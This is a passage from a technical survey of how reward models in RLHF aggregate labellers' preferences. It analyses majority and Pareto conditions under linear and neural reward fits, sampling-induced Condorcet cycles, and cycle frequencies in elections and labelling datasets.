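Xiao and colleagues present Theorem 3.3 as an explanation of why reward-based training works well in practice although it violates the majority conditions in theory. They argue that developers pay for only one label per comparison, and that the violations then disappear. They concede that this is "largely incidental", a result of the cost of labelling, and warn that developers who start collecting several labels per pair could lose the benefit.

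The theorem treats each prompt separately, but a reward model is a single network that learns from many prompts at once. If a developer picks a labeller at random for each comparison, the expected loss equals the average loss over all labellers. Each pair of responses to a single prompt gets one label, a 0 or a 1. Across a thousand very similar prompts, about 600 labels will favour the response corresponding to B over the one corresponding to A, and about 400 will favour the one corresponding to A. If the network gives corresponding responses the same rewards on every prompt, it fits the proportions 0.6 and 0.4 rather than single votes. The solution is then close to the five-labeller fit, with A ranked first and given a 58% chance of beating B. Collecting one label per pair satisfies the majority conditions only to the extent that the network memorises individual labels, which developers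 try to prevent, as Ouyang and colleagues did with InstructGPT.

The puzzle may also be smaller than it looks, because developers commonly judge a model by how often people prefer its responses to another model's. By definition, the response with the highest Borda score wins the highest average proportion of its comparisons with the others. A method that follows Borda scores should therefore do well on such a test, even when it passes over a Condorcet winner. In the five-labeller example, A wins 70% of its comparisons and B wins 60%.

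Xiao and colleagues describe their work as primarily theoretical, and the theorem alone can't show that trained models are good because they follow majorities. One could test this explanation on a dataset with several labels per pair by training one reward model on all the votes and another on a single randomly chosen vote per pair, with the same number of comparisons for each. If the explanation is right, the model trained on single votes should agree with the majority more often on prompts it hasn't seen. If networks average over similar prompts, the two models should agree with the majority about equally often.

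## Reward models that score features instead of separate responses

The results on reward fitting so far assume that training can set each response's reward independently. Real reward models don't allow this. A language model turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers, known as features or an embedding, and a final layer turns those numbers into a reward, so adjusting the final layer changes the rewards of many responses at once. Under this restriction, fitting a reward can reverse even a preference that every labeller shares.

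### Linear rewards and attainable rankings

In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Luise Ge and colleagues study the simplest model of this kind. Each response y has a fixed list of d features, x(y), and its reward is a weighted sum of them:

r(y) = θ · x(y) = θ1 x1(y) + ... + θd xd(y)

Training adjusts only the weights θ, as it does when a developer keeps the language model fixed and trains the final layer. The paper assumes that each labeller also ranks responses by a weighted sum of the same features, using personal weights that nobody observes.

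A ranking is attainable if some choice of weights produces it without ties. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives an example with a single feature, whose values for three responses are 0, 1 and 2. A positive weight ranks the responses 2, 1, 0 and a negative weight ranks them 0, 1, 2, so the other four rankings are unattainable. With d features, every ranking of up to d + 1 responses is attainable unless the responses' feature vectors are arranged in some special way, such as three on one line.

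Embeddings often have hundreds or thousands of entries, so nine responses to one prompt would rarely be a problem on their own. The restriction matters because the same weights must score the responses to every prompt, and a large training set contains far more comparisons than the embedding has entries.

In voting theory, Pareto optimality requires a ranking to respect every preference that all voters share. Some linear reward always satisfies this condition here, because each labeller's own ranking is attainable and respects all the shared preferences. Pairwise majority consistency, also from voting theory, requires the rule to return the ranking formed by the defeats whenever they form one. Here the condition has to be limited to cases where that ranking is attainable. Otherwise no rule could always satisfy it, because the majority ranking can be unattainable even when every labeller's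 ranking is attainable.

### Six responses in near-identical pairs

Ge and colleagues prove that fitting a linear reward violates both conditions for a wide class of losses. The loss for one vote is ℓ(t), where t is the rejected response's reward minus the chosen one's. For Bradley-Terry, ℓ(t) = log(1 + exp(t)). The theorem covers every ℓ that falls below ℓ(0) somewhere and is either strictly convex or both convex and nondecreasing.

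The proof starts with three responses, a, b and c, with features (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). Suppose three of five labellers rank them a, b, c and the other two rank them in the opposite order. The three feature vectors don't lie on one line, so two weights can produce any reward gaps between the responses, and the features don't yet restrict the fit. The Bradley-Terry rewards are evenly spaced, at about 0.54, 0.27 and 0. Only the weights (0.27, 0) produce these rewards, so the second feature has no effect on them.

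Next, each response gets a near-copy. The table uses one choice of distances for the copies. Three labellers have the weights (1, 4) and two have the weights (−1, 0).

| Response | Features | Score for three labellers | Score for two labellers | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 6 | −2 | 0.533 |
| a′ | (1.9, 1) | 5.9 | −1.9 | 0.511 |
| b | (1, 1) | 5 | −1 | 0.312 |
| b′ | (0.9, 1) | 4.9 | −0.9 | 0.290 |
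| c′ | (−0.1, 0.05) | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.018 |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All five labellers prefer c′ to c, but the Bradley-Terry fit, with weights of about (0.22, 0.09), gives c the higher reward. This violates Pareto optimality. It also violates pairwise majority consistency, because the weights (1, 4) would produce the majority ranking a, a′, b, b′, c′, c.

Moving from c to c′ lowers the first feature by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.05, so c′ gets the higher reward only if the second weight is more than twice the first. The two responses are so similar that ranking them in the wrong order barely increases the loss. Their comparison adds 0.702 to the average labeller's loss, against 0.693 if their rewards were equal. The other 14 pairs therefore determine the weights. The model reverses the labellers' unanimous preference for c′ only because it scores features. If training could set each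 response's reward separately, c′ would get a much higher reward than c, because their Borda scores are 2.6 and 1.6.

For other losses, the paper chooses the size of the majority and the position of c′ to suit ℓ. When the copies coincide with the originals, each comparison between two different groups occurs four times, so the best weights are the same as for three responses. Moving the copies slightly apart changes the best weights only slightly, and c′ still gets the lower reward. The published proof contains an error, which Nasipuri and colleagues also note. It gives the larger group the weights (1, 1), under which c would rank above c′. The theorem still holds, because weights such as (1, 4) correct the error.

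Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) show in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that four responses are enough for a violation. They explain that disagreement among labellers keeps the weights small, so the fit uses its limited weights where they reduce the loss most, on comparisons that are common or whose responses have very different features.

Even one labeller can produce the problem if something else limits the weights. Suppose a labeller with weights (0.5, 1) judges responses at (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.1, 0.1). The labeller ranks the first response highest and the third above the second. If θ must have length 1, the Bradley-Terry fit is about (1.00, 0.06), which ranks the third response last. Without the limit, training could keep scaling up the labeller's own weights and would rank all three correctly.

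### Rules that use only the defeats

Ge and colleagues also consider a loss with one majority label per pair, the change that Xiao and colleagues proposed for unrestricted rewards. For linear rewards, this loss satisfies pairwise majority consistency if ℓ never decreases and can fall below ℓ(0). Each pair has only one label, so if some weights order every pair as the majority does, scaling them up brings every term arbitrarily close to its minimum. Any ranking that contradicts a majority leaves at least one term at ℓ(0) or above.

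This argument relies on weights that can grow without limit. For unrestricted rewards, a penalty on large rewards fixed the corresponding proof, and any positive penalty preserved the order. Here a penalty on θ can cause the violation, as the one-labeller example shows, so a developer would have to make the penalty very small.

Ranking by Copeland score is Pareto optimal when rewards are unrestricted, meaning that it always respects unanimous preferences. When rewards must be linear, however, no rule that depends only on the majority defeats can guarantee this. The proof uses a majority ranking that no linear reward can produce, so every attainable ranking contradicts at least one majority. The defeats don't show whether that majority was narrow or unanimous. For each ranking the rule might return, some group of labellers produces the same defeats but unanimously disagrees with the ranking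 on one pair of responses.

To satisfy both conditions, a rule therefore needs to know which preferences are unanimous. The paper proposes *leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality*, which works as follows:

1. List every pair on which all labellers agree, and require the final ranking to respect them.
2. Put first the response with the highest Copeland score among those that some linear reward can rank first under these requirements.
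3. Fill second place in the same way, keeping the first place fixed, and continue to the end.

The rule satisfies Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency. It also satisfies majority consistency and winner monotonicity, the condition that moving the winner up in someone's ranking can't make it lose. In the six-response example, it returns the majority ranking.

Each test of whether a response can take a place is a linear program, a standard problem of optimising a linear quantity under linear constraints. Nine responses need at most 45 such tests, and the number grows with the square of the number of responses. A developer can apply the rule without complete rankings, but must know which pairs are unanimous and which response wins each pair. A developer with few labels can only estimate both. The rule also fixes only the order of the responses. Many different weights produce the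 same order but may give quite different rewards to responses that nobody has labelled.

Other voting rules lose some of their properties when the ranking has to come from a linear reward model. The Kemeny rule picks the ranking that disagrees with the fewest individual votes, and it normally respects unanimous preferences. If it may choose only among rankings that a linear model can produce, it can reverse a unanimous preference. The paper is theoretical and doesn't test whether its own rule trains a better language model.

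### More flexible rewards and more even data

Hollender and Kraiczy keep ordinary loss-based training and ask whether a more flexible reward or better data would restore Pareto optimality. Their "labellers" are written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, each of which favours one response in a pair. Three principles often all favour the same response, which is rare among many people, so reversing a unanimous preference matters more in this setting.

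Replacing the weighted sum with a polynomial in the features does not guarantee either condition. The paper proves that for every fixed degree there are responses for which the best-fitting polynomial violates both. In one such case, two of three labellers care only about the first feature, x1, and the third cares only about the second, x2. One response is slightly higher on both features than its near-copy, so all three prefer it. Among the other responses, every gain in x1 comes with a larger loss in x2, so the best-fitting polynomial is close to −x1 − x2. It ranks these other responses as the majority does, because those with a higher x1 have a lower total, but it gives the unanimously preferred response a lower reward than its near-copy.

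The construction needs 8 responses for polynomials of degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. For any given set of responses, a polynomial of high enough degree could give each one its own reward, and the violation of Pareto optimality would disappear. The theorem shows only that no fixed degree is safe for every dataset. A second theorem extends the failure to neural networks with one hidden layer and suitable limits on their parameters. That construction uses 27 responses for a layer of two units and 1,683 for a layer of ten. The paper conjectures that deeper networks and transformers have the same problem but doesn't prove it.

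Better data can make linear rewards satisfy Pareto optimality. When labellers and rewards are linear, a comparison depends only on the difference between the two responses' features, which has a direction and a length. The paper proves that Pareto optimality holds if the differences in the data cover all directions evenly and have equal lengths, at least two labellers differ in direction, and the loss meets mild conditions, as Bradley-Terry's does. It then holds for every possible pair of responses, including pairs that nobody compared.

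The proof relies on symmetry. With even data, each labeller's loss depends only on the length of θ and its angle to that labeller's weights, and for a given length the loss falls as the angle shrinks. If θ contradicts a preference that all labellers share, turning it towards that shared direction without changing its length reduces its angle to every labeller's weights. Every labeller's loss then falls, so θ wasn't optimal.

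A developer can easily make all feature differences the same length by dividing each one by its length before computing the loss. In the six-response example, the difference between c and c′ originally has length 0.11, while the difference between a and c has length 2.24. After this adjustment, the Bradley-Terry weights are about (0.03, 0.92) and put all six responses in the majority order. The directions in the example are still uneven, so equal lengths alone don't guarantee this result in general. The ranking can also fail when the directions are even but the lengths are unequal, as a counterexample in the paper shows.

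Covering directions evenly is much harder in an embedding with hundreds of entries. The paper suggests reweighting comparisons or collecting more of them, but it doesn't calculate how many a developer would need and includes no experiments.

Pairwise majority consistency can still fail with perfectly even data. Dong and colleagues say the paper shows that reweighting the loss can enforce both conditions, but the paper doesn't prove this for reweighting or for majority consistency. Hollender and Kraiczy also doubt that majority consistency is desirable here. If 51% of the votes follow one set of weights and 49% another, the condition requires the reward to follow the larger group entirely, and a shift of two percentage points would make it follow the other group instead. A compromise between the two groups may be better.

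### Linear programs that measure the misfit

Nasipuri and colleagues give each response y its own correction, or slack, s(y), so that its reward becomes θ · x(y) + s(y). They don't assume that labellers are linear or that a developer can choose the comparisons. In the one-feature example, where the three responses have values 0, 1 and 2 and the weight is 1, a slack of 1.001 moves the middle response to first place.

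The first method minimizes the total slack, Σ |s(y)|, under two constraints. The winner of each pair must have a reward at least η higher than the loser's, where η is a small positive margin, and every weight must lie between −1 and 1. If the defeats contain a cycle, the method first sorts the responses by how many others defeat them and drops the defeats that go against this order. This never drops a unanimous preference or a defeat by a Condorcet winner. The rewards with slack therefore satisfy Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency, and put a Condorcet winner first.

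The whole calculation is a single linear program that always has a solution. The Copeland-based rule may need a linear program for almost every pair, and it returns nothing if no linear reward respects all the unanimous preferences, which can happen when labellers' preferences don't come from linear rewards.

The guarantee is weak, because slack can produce any ranking even when all the weights are zero. With m responses, the first method needs a total slack of at most η⌊m²/4⌋, so a small total may only mean that η is small. If the slack is zero, the weights alone order every retained pair correctly. But positive slack doesn't prove that no weights could do so, because the margin may be too large.

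A separate test determines whether the retained defeats are attainable. They are unless one can multiply their feature differences (winner minus loser) by non-negative numbers, not all zero, so that the results add up to zero. For the ranking 1, 2, 0 in the one-feature example, the difference for 1 over 2 is −1 and the difference for 1 over 0 is 1. These add up to zero, so no weight can produce both defeats.

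New responses have no slack, so they can be scored only with the weights θ. Minimising slack can give poor weights. In the paper's example, one labeller ranks four responses, each with a single feature, in the order −1, −2, 60, −3 from best to worst. A negative weight needs the least slack but reverses four of the six pairs, while any positive weight reverses only two. A second method therefore also penalises, with strength λ, each pair on which the weights alone fall short of the margin.

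The paper's guarantees cover the reward with slack, but not the weights by themselves. Both methods choose their weights from the defeats and the features, without using the sizes of the majorities. Ge and colleagues' theorem about such rules therefore applies, so for some groups of labellers the weights will reverse a unanimous preference, whatever the value of λ.

Nasipuri and colleagues ran a test on real preferences with data from the Habermas Machine, a system that drafts statements to help groups find common ground. In each of 2,710 elections, five people ranked four statements written by a language model. Each trial used 500 elections, or 2,000 statements, with embeddings of 768 entries. The table gives the average percentage of pairs that the weights alone put in the wrong order.

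| Method | All pairs | Unanimous pairs | Other majorities | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least slack | 1.59 | 0.65 | 1.91 | 309 |
| Slack with penalty | 1.39 | 0.44 | 1.72 | 722 |
| Bradley-Terry | 17.51 | 2.24 | 22.71 | 2,979 |

The paper reports a 16.12% reduction from Bradley-Terry's error rate of 17.51%, but this is the difference in percentage points. The relative reduction is about 92%.

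The comparison favours the new methods because they are fitted directly to the majorities used to score them, while a standard Bradley-Terry model is fitted to individual votes. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to majority labels would be a fairer baseline. The paper also measures errors on the same pairs it used for fitting. Each election has four statements, which give three independent feature differences, so 500 elections give 1,500, only about twice the number of weights. With 256 elections or fewer, the weights could almost always order every pair correctly, even if the rankings were random. The results show that the methods fit known majorities well, but a test on new elections would be needed to show that they can predict majorities they were not fitted to.

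On artificial data with 11 labellers, 50 responses and 25 features, the method with the penalty again reversed the fewest pairs, and its lead over Bradley-Terry grew as the labellers disagreed more. With six responses and five features, neither new method reversed any pair, as expected when every ranking is attainable.

### Splitting the loss between features and disagreement

Dong and colleagues give an exact formula that splits a reward's excess loss over a perfect table of proportions into embedding loss and agreement cost. They let the score be any function of the features, so the only restriction is that responses with identical features get identical rewards.

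Let P be the labellers' proportion for a pair, and let P̃ be the average proportion over all pairs with the same features. The excess loss is the sum of two average Kullback-Leibler divergences:

Excess loss = average D(P ‖ P̃) + average D(P̃ ‖ σ(r(y) − r(y')))

The first term, the embedding loss, measures the differences in proportions that the features discard. The second, the agreement cost, measures how badly the reward fits what remains. The split is exact because pairs with the same features must have the same reward gap, so only their average proportion affects how well that gap fits.

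The paper's example is the three-response Condorcet paradox, with its three majorities of 2/3. The responses have the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). If the reward model uses only the first feature, it must give y1 and y3 equal rewards because they have the same value for that feature. Against y2, one of them has a proportion of 2/3 and the other 1/3, which average to a tie at 1/2. Giving all three responses the same reward reproduces this tie exactly. If the model uses both features, it can distinguish all three responses, but no reward fits the preferences because the log-odds around the cycle don't sum to zero. The best fit again gives all three the same reward.

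| Features used | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |
| Both | 0 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

These are averages over pairs of different responses, with the best possible reward in each row. Dropping the second feature hides the cycle but doesn't improve the fit. A model that uses all the features can also represent any reward that uses only some of them, so adding features can't raise the lowest possible total.

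Dong and colleagues nevertheless describe a trade-off in which an intermediate number of features may be best. They prove that as features are added, a lower bound on the embedding loss falls and a lower bound on the agreement cost rises. Neither result implies that the lowest achievable sum of the loss and the cost ever rises.

Their experiments use artificial data and three public datasets. Jester contains people's ratings of jokes, which the researchers converted into pairwise preferences. Sushi contains rankings of types of sushi, and MT-Bench contains human judgements of chatbot replies in multi-turn conversations. The features for the public datasets came from pretrained sentence encoders. For each number of features, the researchers grouped items with the same features and fitted one score per group by gradient descent. They also calculated the split for DPO.

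In each dataset, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the number of features grew. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number, though for MT-Bench the authors say only that it "may be". They present these results as graphs, without a table of losses or a measure of how often cycles occurred, so readers can't compare how much loss disagreement causes in the three datasets.

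The trade-off alone cannot explain an intermediate minimum. Gradient descent may have stopped before reaching the best scores, which is more likely with many groups. With the pretrained encoders, adding a feature may also have rearranged the groups instead of only dividing them. For DPO, the researchers kept the language model fixed and averaged its implied rewards within each group, so they did not look for the best reward at each number of features.

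The results therefore don't support choosing coarser features to avoid cycles. Coarser features could still help when labels are scarce, because a model with fewer features is less able to fit noise. Testing that would require measuring the loss on labels not used in the fitting, whereas these experiments measure how well the scores fit the proportions they were fitted to.

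## How many labellers a defeat rests on and how often cycles occur

Labellers usually stand in for a larger population, such as everyone who will use the model, and a developer sees only a sample of that population's judgements. So "y defeats y'" can mean either that most of the recorded comparisons favour y or that most of the population would favour y if everyone judged the pair. With only a few labellers per pair, the recorded majority often differs from the population's. The recorded majorities can even form a cycle when the population's majorities form a ranking.

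### How many labellers it takes to get the direction right

Suppose 60% of the population prefers y to y', and the developer picks labellers at random. A single labeller prefers y with probability 0.6. In a panel of three, y wins if two or three labellers prefer it, and the probability of this is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ = 0.648. A panel of five raises this only to 0.683. The panel needs 67 labellers for y to win at least 95% of the time.

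| Population's support for y | 1 labeller right | 3 labellers right | 5 labellers right | Odd panel needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 57% | 59% | about 270 |
| 60% | 60% | 65% | 68% | 67 |
| 70% | 70% | 78% | 84% | 17 |
| 80% | 80% | 90% | 94% | 7 |
| 90% | 90% | 97% | 99% | 3 |

Halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of labellers needed to detect a majority preference. At 51% support, a developer would need nearly 6,800. Three to five labels per pair, as in HelpSteer3-Preference, are enough to detect a lopsided preference but not a close one.

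A fourth label doesn't help a developer who has to pick a winner. If 60% of labellers prefer y, a sample of four often ties. When a coin flip breaks those ties, y wins 64.8% of the time, the same as with three labellers.

A developer can also use a vote to infer which response the population prefers. Suppose the developer knows that support for y is either 60% or 40%, and thinks both equally likely before the vote. Each vote for y multiplies the odds that support is 60% by 1.5, and each vote for y' divides them by 1.5. Only the difference between the two vote counts matters, so a 3-to-2 vote for y makes it 60% likely that y has the majority, just as a single vote for y does. A 5-to-0 vote makes it 88% likely. In both a 3-to-1 vote and a 30-to-10 vote, y gets 75% of the votes, but the first gives odds of 2.25 to 1 and the second more than 3,000 to 1.

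These figures are for labellers drawn at random from the population. If the people a developer can hire have different preferences from the users, a larger panel may match the users' majority less often than a smaller one. For example, if 60% of users prefer y but only 45% of the available labellers do, a single labeller matches the users' majority 45% of the time, and the majority of a panel of 67 matches it only about 21% of the time.

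### What agreement rates say about majorities

A developer doesn't know the population's support for each response, but can get some idea of it from how often labellers agree. If P is the support for y, two randomly chosen labellers agree with probability P² + (1 − P)², which equals (1 + margin²)/2. At 60% support the margin is 0.2, so two labellers agree 52% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected if each chose at random.

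The contractors who labelled InstructGPT's data agreed 72.6% of the time. If all their pairs were equally contested, this would mean a margin of about 0.67, or a majority of 84%, and the majority among three labellers would favour the response most labellers prefer 93% of the time. But the agreement rate would be almost the same if 45% of the pairs were unanimous and 55% were evenly split, in which case most pairs would have no majority. A developer needs the votes on each pair to tell these cases apart.

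Designers seem to agree less than those contractors did. *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier dataset, DesignPref, in which 20 designers made 12,000 comparisons of user interfaces. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.25. When labellers choose between two options and neither is favoured overall, alpha is close to the average squared margin. An alpha of 0.25 would then correspond to a typical margin of 0.5, or a 75% majority.

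### Cycles that come from sampling

Labels can form a cycle even when the population's majority preferences don't. Suppose 60% of the population prefers y1 to y2, 60% prefers y2 to y3, and 60% prefers y1 to y3, and a different labeller judges each pair. The labels form the cycle y1 over y2, y2 over y3, y3 over y1 if the first two labellers side with the majority and the third doesn't, which has probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144. The opposite cycle has probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.096, so the labels contain a cycle 24% of the time.

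If the labellers chose by tossing coins, the record would contain a cycle 25% of the time. The frequency of cycles in single labels is therefore almost no evidence of whether the population has a majority ranking. Adding labels makes cycles rarer, but slowly. If a separate panel judges each pair and gets the direction right with probability q, the chance of a cycle is q(1 − q). This is 23% with three labellers per pair, 22% with five and about 5% with 67.

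With more responses, a record without a cycle becomes very unlikely. Nine responses form 36 pairs. If 60% of the population prefers the higher-ranked response in every pair, and a different labeller judges each pair, the labels contain no cycle only about once in 67,000 times. If each label were a coin toss, this would happen about once in 189,000 times.

Having the same labellers judge all the pairs can remove these cycles. Suppose 60% of the population ranks the responses y1, y2, y3 and the other 40% ranks them in the opposite order, so the majority choice in each pair has 60% support, as before. If three randomly chosen labellers each rank all three responses, at least two of them share a ranking. The panel's majorities follow that ranking, so they cannot form a cycle, and they match the population's majority order 65% of the time. With three separate labellers for each pair, all three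 defeats are correct only 27% of the time. Other populations can still produce cycles from complete rankings, as in the Condorcet paradox.

### Labellers who rank at random

Voting theorists often assume that every ranking is equally likely, which they call impartial culture. Three labellers and three responses then have 6³ = 216 equally likely profiles. A cycle occurs only when the labellers hold the three rankings of the Condorcet paradox, one each. They can do so in six ways for each direction of the cycle, so 12 of the 216 profiles, or 5.6%, contain a cycle.

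Consistent rankings make cycles much rarer than the 25% rate for single labels on separate pairs. A labeller who ranks y1 above y2 ranks y2 above y3 only a third of the time, because y3 is equally likely to come first, second or last. The judgements that make up a cycle therefore tend not to occur together.

Adding labellers makes a cycle more likely here, up to a limit of about 8.8%. One can calculate the limit from the covariances that Liu and colleagues use in one of their proofs. With many labellers, the margins of y1 over y2, y2 over y3 and y3 over y1 behave like three normal variables, each pair of which has a correlation of −1/3. The chance that all three are positive is

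1/8 + 3 arcsin(−1/3)/(4π) ≈ 0.0439

and doubling this to include the opposite cycle gives 0.0877. A large panel doesn't remove the cycles because there is no population majority for it to find. Every pair is an even split in the population, so chance decides each of the panel's majorities, however many labellers there are.

The number of responses affects how often cycles occur more than the number of labellers does. In simulations with 25 random labellers, there was no Condorcet winner in 8.4% of cases with three responses, 24.2% with five and 47.5% with ten. Voting theorists call this random model impartial culture and regard it as a worst case because it leaves out every reason people might have for agreeing.

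### The theorems of Liu and colleagues

Liu and colleagues fix the number of labellers m, each of whom ranks all n responses, and study what happens as n grows. They use the Luce model, which gives each response a positive weight λ. A labeller builds a ranking from the top down, at each step picking one of the remaining responses with probability proportional to its weight. If three responses have weights 3, 2 and 1, the labeller ranks them in that order with probability 3/6 × 2/3 = 1/3. If all the weights are equal, every ranking is equally likely, which is the model known as impartial culture.

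Their first result is that, with at least three labellers, the probability of a majority cycle is at least

1 − c1 exp(−c2 n)

for some positive constants c1 and c2. The chance that the panel's majorities contain no cycle therefore falls at least exponentially as responses multiply. With equal weights, the constants are the same for any number of labellers. With unequal weights, the theorem requires every weight to lie between fixed bounds A and B, and the constants depend on m, A and B. Xiao and colleagues cite the paper for a polynomial approach to one, but the version accepted for publication proves an exponential one.

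The proof uses another way to generate the same rankings. Each labeller gives every response an independent random waiting time, drawn from an exponential distribution with rate λ, and ranks the responses from shortest time to longest. A response with a larger weight tends to have a shorter time. Because the times are independent, cycles occur independently in groups of three responses that share no members. Each group has at least some fixed chance of containing a cycle, so the chance that no group contains one shrinks geometrically as the number of groups grows.

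For three labellers with equal weights, each group of three responses avoids a cycle with probability 17/18, so the probability of no cycle among n responses is at most (17/18)^(n/3), with n/3 rounded down. This bound guarantees a 16% chance of a cycle with nine responses and a 99% chance with 243. The true chances are higher because the proof ignores groups that share a response. The proof for four labellers uses groups of four responses instead, because four labellers can't produce a cycle of three without ties.

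With unequal weights the guarantee is far weaker. Except for four labellers, it is

P(cycle) ≥ 1 − exp(−(A²/(6B²))^m × (n − 2)/3)

If there are five labellers and the largest weight is twice the smallest, the formula guarantees a 99% chance of a cycle only once there are about 110 million responses. A cycle would probably appear with far fewer, but the formula doesn't show how many.

The second result is that, with weights between fixed bounds, the probability of a Condorcet winner (a response that defeats all the others) falls to zero in proportion to n^(1 − m/l), apart from logarithmic factors. Here l is m/2, rounded up if m is odd.

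| Labellers | Rate at which Condorcet winners disappear |
|---|---|
| 3 | n^(−1/2) |
| 5 | n^(−2/3) |
| 7 | n^(−3/4) |
| 4, 6 or any larger even number | n^(−1) |

A rough calculation explains the exponent. A response y can't be the Condorcet winner if another response is above it in l of the m rankings. Suppose y is in the top fraction u of every ranking. A given rival is above y in any particular l rankings with probability at most about u^l, so it is likely that none of n rivals is above y in l rankings only if n × u^l is at most about 1. This makes u about n^(−1/l). The chance that y is this near the top of all m rankings is about u^m, or n^(−m/l). Multiplying by the n responses that could be y gives n^(1 − m/l).

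With three labellers and 100 responses, a Condorcet winner would have to be in roughly the top ten of all three rankings. Any one response has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of this, so there is a winner in about 1 case in 10. As responses are added, the chance of a winner falls faster for panels with an even number of labellers, because a tie is enough to stop a response from being the Condorcet winner.

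Sauermann proved the rate for odd panels with equal weights in 2022, and Liu and colleagues extended it to unequal weights. The probability still falls to zero if a few labellers rank the responses arbitrarily, as long as enough others follow the Luce model. In a panel of seven, two labellers could rank arbitrarily.

Liu and colleagues find it surprising that Condorcet winners disappear even when the model favours one option. In their simulations, which match the predicted rate, the favoured response has at most 1.65 times the weight of the others. This is a mild advantage, since at most about 62% of the population would prefer it to any given rival. The same thing can happen to a much stronger favourite. If one response has nine times the weight of every other, 90% of the population prefers it to each rival, but most members of a panel of five will prefer the rival in 0.86% of comparisons.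 With 117 rivals, about one is expected to defeat the favourite, and a single defeat is enough to stop it from being the panel's Condorcet winner.

### A population that one reward fits exactly

The Luce model also determines the proportions in the whole population. A labeller prefers yi to yj if yi has the shorter waiting time. Adding up the chance that yi's time ends at each moment t while yj's is still running gives

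P(yi ≻ yj) = ∫ λi exp(−λi t) exp(−λj t) dt = λi/(λi + λj)

where the integral runs from zero to infinity. Now set each response's reward to the logarithm of its weight, r(yi) = log λi. The proportion becomes exp(r(yi))/(exp(r(yi)) + exp(r(yj))), which is the Bradley-Terry formula. A single reward therefore reproduces every proportion in the population exactly, and the population has no majority cycle. If all the weights are equal, every pair is an even split, and equal rewards reproduce that too.

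The cycles in the theorems arise because the panel stays fixed while the number of responses grows. Each new response adds comparisons in which a few labellers may happen to disagree with the population's majority, and eventually some of these chance disagreements form a cycle. If the number of responses stays fixed and the panel grows, the panel's proportions approach the population's, and the cycles disappear unless some weights are equal.

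Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, can be used to calculate how many labellers are enough to make cycles unlikely. Suppose nine responses have different weights and every population majority is at least 60%. The chance that a panel of m labellers fails to show a given majority is at most exp(−0.02m). There are 36 pairs, so the chance of any failure is at most 36 exp(−0.02m), which is below 5% with 329 labellers. With a panel of that size, all 36 defeats are correct, and therefore contain no cycle, at least 95% of the time.

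Liu and colleagues conclude from the first theorem that, with high probability, a reward model can't capture human preferences and models trained with RLHF will fail to represent them. Their assumptions don't support this conclusion about a population, because under the Luce model a reward represents the population perfectly. It fails to represent only the majorities that arise by chance in a small panel, and a developer who wants to serve the population should not try to reproduce them.

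The conclusion holds if the panel is the whole group that matters. For example, if a committee of five had to choose among thousands of responses, its cycles would be real disagreements about what to choose. The theorem that no reward can capture a majority cycle still holds. But a model in which everyone draws rankings from the same weights can't show that such cycles are common in a population, because it rules them out. Showing that would require a model with groups that want different things, like the three labellers of the Condorcet paradox.

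Liu and colleagues defend the focus on many responses by noting that there are finitely many labellers, while a language model can generate unlimited responses. This is true, but it makes the fixed bounds on the weights hard to justify. The bounds imply that at least some fixed share of people prefer even the worst response to the best. Most possible responses to a prompt would be nonsense, which nearly everyone would rank below a good answer. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that labellers typically rank only a few responses.

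In its one calculation about populations, their paper divides a large population into six groups by how members rank three responses. If every possible split among these groups is equally likely, about 6% of splits produce a majority cycle. So cycles don't require a very special population, but nothing suggests that real populations are spread evenly over the possible splits. For real cases, the paper cites a 2001 article on a large electorate.

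### How often elections contain cycles

Elections provide much more data on majority cycles than labelling does. In one summary of 37 studies, 25 of 265 elections (9.4%) had a cycle. This rate is probably too high, since researchers are more likely to report an election that contains a cycle. Larger collections, gathered without looking for cycles, show lower rates when there are many voters.

| Source of the rankings | Voters in each election | Elections with a cycle |
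|---|---|---|
| Non-political online polls | at least 10 | 17% |
| Non-political online polls | at least 100 | 2.1% |
| Non-political online polls | at least 300 | 1.2% |
| Three-candidate contests drawn from 84 real elections | 350 to 1,957 | 0.7% |
| Three-candidate contests drawn from US survey ratings | 759 to 2,521 | 0.4% |

The figures for online polls come from Andrew Myers, who runs a voting website and analysed 10,354 of its polls. The larger polls contain far fewer cycles than the smaller ones, whereas they would contain slightly more if voters ranked at random. One would expect this if most populations have a majority ranking that small groups often fail to reproduce. The polls don't prove that explanation, because large and small polls may differ in their subjects and in how many options they offer.

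Cycles also become rarer with more voters in simulations that place voters and candidates in a space of opinions, where voters prefer nearby candidates. In one such model of three-candidate elections, cycles occurred in 5% of elections with 100 voters, 0.5% with 1,000 and 0.06% with 10,000.

Cycles sometimes occur in large elections. A database of 189 ranked elections in the United States between 2004 and 2022 contains one, from a 2021 city council race in Minneapolis. Another occurred in a 2022 school board race in Oakland, California. One of the three majorities in that cycle was 11,370 votes to 11,322, so a few dozen voters could have removed the cycle.

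These rates may not apply to language models. If candidates lie along a line from left to right and voters prefer those nearest to them, majority cycles cannot occur. Responses to a prompt can differ in accuracy, length, tone and caution at once, so labellers have more ways to disagree. Labelling panels are also much smaller than the electorates in the table. Even if populations of users rarely have cycles, a record based on three or five labellers per pair could have many.

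### Majority cycles among labellers

Measuring majority cycles among labellers requires at least three responses to the same prompt and several people's judgements of every pair. HelpSteer3-Preference has only two responses per prompt and PRISM has only one rater per conversation, so neither is suitable.

The TASTE dataset has the right structure, though it contains images instead of text. Zhu and colleagues recruited ten professional designers and split them into two groups of five. For each prompt, every designer in a group compared all six pairs of designs from four image generators. They judged the designs on nine criteria, including typography and colour harmony, with 80 prompts for each.

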